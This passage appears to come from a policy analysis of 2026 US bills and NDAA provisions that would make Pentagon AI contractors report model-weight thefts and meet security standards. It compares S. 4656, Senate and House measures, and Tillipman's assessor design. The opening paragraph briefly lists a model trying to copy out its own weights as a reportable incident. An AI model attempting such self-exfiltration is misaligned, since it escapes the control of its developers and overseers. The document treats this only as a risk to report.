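The most detailed text is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced on June 2, 2026. Section 5 would require the Pentagon to put a reporting clause in its AI contracts. A developer would have 72 hours after discovery to report the theft of model weights, unauthorized access to them, or credible evidence of an attempt. The same deadline would apply if a foreign adversary tried to obtain sensitive AI information through insiders, if somebody tampered with training data or checkpoints, or if a model tried to copy out its own weights. The deadline would be seven days for serious vulnerabilities and worrying new behavior, such as a marked increase in a model's hacking ability.

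The clause would cover any model "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided by the contractor". If a spy copied an experimental model from a research cluster, the developer would have to tell the Pentagon, even if the Pentagon had never bought that model. FedRAMP and the DFARS do not require developers to report such a theft.

The Pentagon would have to include the clause in contracts signed 30 days or more after enactment and add it to earlier ones within 90 days. The bill's definition of a contract includes any "other agreement", which should cover the 2025 prototype awards. If a developer refused to sign the amendment, the Pentagon could decline to extend the agreement or add tasks to it.

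The Pentagon would pass each report to the contracting officer, US Cyber Command and the NSA's AI security center, among others. It would also have to notify the armed services committees within seven days, so Congress would learn of thefts that the developer and the Pentagon might both prefer to keep secret.

Section 5 would not itself make weights harder to steal. It sets no minimum level of protection and includes no audits or penalties, so enforcement would depend on ordinary contract remedies. Developers also can't report thefts they don't detect. The main benefit would be early warning. Officials who know that a foreign state has a particular model can prepare for its use and tell other developers how the thieves got in.

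Some details need work. The clause would bind a company only after the secretary designates its model as a frontier model, and Section 5 sets no deadline for the designation. A weakness that could let someone copy the weights seems to fit both the 72-hour and the seven-day categories. The Pentagon could clarify this in its guidance, but that is not due until 90 days after enactment, two months after the clause would start appearing in new contracts.

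The rest of the bill may be a bigger obstacle. It would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two subjects on which Anthropic refused to compromise. The administration fought Anthropic over those limits, so it is unlikely to support them in a statute.

### Regular disclosure, or a review before bidding

In October, Gillibrand joined Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, in proposing a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that it would give the Pentagon 180 days to write disclosure rules for companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to describe their security practices, including who has access to model weights and training. They would also have to report thefts and vulnerabilities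 on the same schedule as in S. 4656, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

The regular certification improves on S. 4656, because a company that certified falsely could be liable under the False Claims Act. But the bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so a developer that truthfully reported that 500 people could copy its weights would have met its duty.

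The clause also needs to specify whether the $100 million threshold refers to an agreement's ceiling or to the money committed, because the four 2025 awards each qualify only under the first definition.

In a May 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that pushed for Section 1513, proposed the stronger condition that companies pass a review to be eligible for contracts. If the review covered weight security, it would provide the verification that both Senate bills lack. The passing standard would be hard to set, because no developer would pass if it required protection against state attackers, and a standard that every developer already meets would change nothing. Officials could start with specific controls and publish dates for adding stricter ones.

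### The defense bill for 2027

A provision has a better chance of becoming law as part of the annual defense bill, which is how Section 1513 passed. The House approved its version for fiscal year 2027 in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In the Senate, only the armed services committee had approved a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The bill's contents were still open on November 2, when banks and utilities were asking Congress to add a renewal of a cyber threat-sharing law (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

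The May subcommittee text of the House bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, contains two relevant sections, though their wording may have changed before the House voted. Section 1501 would set up a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It defines an incident by what an AI system does, such as causing unintended harm, so the theft of a model's weights would not normally count. But if a contractor or subcontractor reported a problem in good faith, the Pentagon could not take action against its contracts on the basis of the report alone.

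Section 1512 sets a goal of making new models available on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. The process would include security reviews and have to be consistent with last year's Section 1513. Thirty days is very little time to inspect a developer's training systems, so if officials didn't inspect them before the release, they probably wouldn't inspect them at all.

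Representatives also offered weaker measures as amendments in June, though it is unclear whether the House adopted them. Representative Jackson of Texas proposed guidance for AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting insider threats. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) states that contractors would not have to follow the guidance.

Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed that the Pentagon prepare strategies for protecting model weights from "highly resourced adversaries, including nation-states" (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The Pentagon would also define tiers of advanced AI to inform its purchasing requirements, and would consider borrowing from the rules for Restricted Data, a legal category for information about nuclear weapons. The proposal would not bind developers,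 but the tiers could later determine which companies a security clause covers.

The Senate version may contain something closer to the October bill. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes a bipartisan measure in the defense bill that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows that the committee's June text also has sections on supply chain risk, foreign influence on contractors and reporting on other transaction agreements.

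| Proposal | What it would require of a developer | Covers models the Pentagon did not buy? | How officials would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4656, Section 5 | Report thefts within 72 hours | Yes | No audit |
| October 2026 Senate bill | Disclose security practices and report thefts | Unclear | Developer certifies every 90 days |
| ARI's letter | Pass a review to be eligible for contracts | Depends on the review | The review itself |
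| House bill, Section 1501 (May text) | Nothing, but protects those that report incidents | No | Pentagon tracks reports |
| Jackson amendment | Nothing; offers voluntary guidance | Guidance could cover them | No check |
| Harrigan amendment | Nothing directly | Strategies could cover them | No check |

### Tillipman's design

A clause that required a level of security would need somebody to set the standard and somebody to check that developers meet it. In June, Tillipman proposed a way to divide this work. She was writing about tests of frontier models' abilities, but most of the design would also suit the security of model weights.

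In Tillipman's design, a civilian body publishes the standards and accredited outside assessors apply them. The NSA contributes threat information in a classified annex but doesn't decide which models or companies pass. She would give the public role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, which had reported more than 40 model assessments by May. She objected to the June executive order because it lets the NSA's director classify a model by a secret threshold and gives a developer that disagrees no remedy. A company can challenge the published terms of a purchase, but it might never see the classified test behind them.

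For weight security, the public standard could list the required controls, such as a limit on how many people can copy the weights. The annex could describe how foreign intelligence services currently break in, and assessors with clearances could try the same methods. Developers would know what they had to build without attackers learning how the assessors would test it.

Tillipman would use several assessors partly because a single institution with access to every developer's unreleased models would itself be a security risk. This arrangement suits weight security because an assessor can inspect the systems that hold the weights without taking a copy.

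CAISI lacks the money and legal backing for the job, as Tillipman acknowledges. If each developer chose and paid its own assessor, the design would have the same conflict of interest as FedRAMP has. The government could avoid that by assigning the assessors.

### Seven choices for a drafter

The Pentagon could make most of the choices below under Section 1513 or by negotiating an other transaction agreement. It would need Congress mainly to bind companies that do not agree to the terms.

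| Choice | What the Pentagon could do now | What would need Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Apply the clause to any supplier of a sufficiently capable model | Cover developers with no government business |
| Assets covered | Cover purchased models and their components, and other models by agreement | Impose a duty for models unrelated to any purchase |
| Standard | Require named controls and set dated targets | Set one standard for the whole industry |
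| Who verifies | Send government assessors or assign an outside firm | Give CAISI a permanent legal role and funding |
| Flow-down | Refuse to buy through a host unless the developer accepts the terms | Remove legal limits on subcontract clauses in commercial purchases |
| Remedy | Set repair deadlines, withhold payment or end the contract | Create new fines or forbid a model's release |
| Who pays | Pay a higher price or fund specific security work from its budget | Create a grant program or provide new money |

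A security clause could apply above a certain contract value or above a certain level of model capability. Contract value is easy to measure but doesn't indicate how dangerous a theft would be. A $100 million threshold would miss $1 deals like those OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies, even for the most capable model in the world. A capability threshold would fit the risk better, but if officials relied on the NSA's classified assessments to set it, a company might not be able to tell why the clause applied to it.

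Section 1513 leaves room for argument about what the Pentagon has "acquired". A drafter could avoid much of that argument by naming the assets the clause covers, such as every copy of the weights of the models the developer supplies, wherever the copies are stored, and the checkpoints used to make those models. Unreleased models are harder to include without the developer's consent. The Pentagon could ask for a narrower duty for those models, such as reporting thefts, which would cost the developer much less than rebuilding its research network.

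A promise to withstand state attackers is difficult to test, while a list of controls is easier to check but goes out of date. A clause could combine the two by requiring specific controls immediately and setting a later deadline for reaching SL4.

The clause could use a general standard instead of one written specifically for contractors. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill that would give NIST a year to write standards for AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Congress could take the same approach to securing model weights.

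The Pentagon's experience with contractors' self-assessments is a strong argument for having outsiders check developers' security. There are few enough frontier developers that government assessors could do the work, and they would have no financial reason to be lenient. Other agencies could also accept their findings instead of running separate inspections.

S. 4656 does not expressly require contractors to pass the reporting clause on to suppliers, which is known as a "flow-down" requirement. A cloud company that hosts a model for the Pentagon would have to report a theft it discovered, but might not know about a break-in at the developer's offices. The Pentagon could require the host to get the developer's written agreement to the security terms before offering the model. This requirement should exempt models whose weights are already public.

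If the only penalty for a violation is ending the contract, officials will hesitate to use it against a supplier the military depends on. The Department of Energy's clause on political neutrality is a more usable template because it lets officials demand repairs and withhold payment without ending the contract. A security clause could also let them pause purchases of the developer's newer models, which would hurt the company without taking away the tools that staff already use.

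Frontier developers can afford ordinary controls such as logging and limits on copying, which also benefit them commercially. Protection against the strongest states costs more and mostly benefits the public, so there is a reasonable case for the government to share the cost. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its 2027 defense bill includes a plan for private data centers on military bases, which might give developers better physical security than they could arrange alone.

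With these choices made, the Pentagon could propose a fairly short clause in its next amendment to an existing agreement. The developer would cap outgoing data from every system that holds the weights of a model it supplies, and require two people to approve any copy. An assessor assigned by the Pentagon would test those controls twice a year. If the developer failed a test, it would have 60 days to fix the problem before the Pentagon withheld payment. It would also report any theft or attempted theft of weights, including those of unreleased models, within 72 hours. These deadlines are examples. The clause would not require a new law if the developer agreed to it, but it would not be enough to stop the most capable states from stealing weights.

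### Objections and replies

**The hardest objection to answer is that a clause would not bind developers without contracts.** Neither Anthropic nor Meta is among the eight companies with the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified networks, so a clause limited to those agreements would miss two major developers. A foreign state that found OpenAI too well protected could steal a similar model from a developer the clause didn't cover. The government could cover more developers by using the same clause in civilian and intelligence contracts, since most leading developers want some federal business, but a developer that sold nothing to the government could still ignore it. A clause would also show which measures are practical before Congress imposed them on everyone.

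**High costs shut out small suppliers.** Unlike CMMC, a weight-security clause would need to cover only companies with highly capable models of their own. A small software firm that builds on another company's model would have no weights to guard. If a startup trained a frontier model, it would make more sense to help it pay for security than to exempt it, because a theft from it could do as much damage as a theft from Google. As a precedent, the Senate committee's defense bill includes grants to help small businesses and nontraditional contractors pay for CMMC certification.

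**Secret terms avoid scrutiny.** The government can publish the text of a clause, the companies it covers and how many have passed an assessment without revealing how any of them guards its weights. Tillipman similarly accepts confidential tests but not confidential standards. Congress could receive the details in private, as it would under the notification rule in S. 4656.

**Officials could use a security clause to punish a company.** The Anthropic designation gives developers good reason to worry about this. S. 4656 would give the secretary considerable discretion to decide which models count as frontier models and to demand reports of any other incident he considers important for national security. A hostile official could apply the clause to one company and spare its competitors. A published capability threshold, written findings from an assessor, and a guaranteed period for repairs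 would make that harder. The House bill's protection for good-faith reports would also help, but it covers only action based on the report "alone", so officials could still penalize a company for the weakness the report revealed.

**Requirements slow development.** Some would, but the Pentagon could start with measures that barely affect research, such as a reporting duty or a cap on outgoing data, and consider the more disruptive ones separately. If assessors had already approved a developer's training systems, officials would also have less to check in each new model and could more easily meet the House bill's 30-day goal. That would give developers that dislike waiting for government approval a practical reason to accept the inspection.

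**Terms change with each administration.** Tillipman argues that federal security frameworks outlast the administrations that create them. She traces CMMC back to a 2010 executive order on controlled unclassified information, which was still shaping contracts four presidential terms later. Twenty days after she published that argument, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments, the main check on whether contractors protect the information, though they were still required to protect it. A drafter who wanted the checks to last could ask Congress to put them in the statute and require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees before suspending them. Without a statute, the Pentagon could write them into multiyear agreements, but a later administration and the developer could still agree to drop them.
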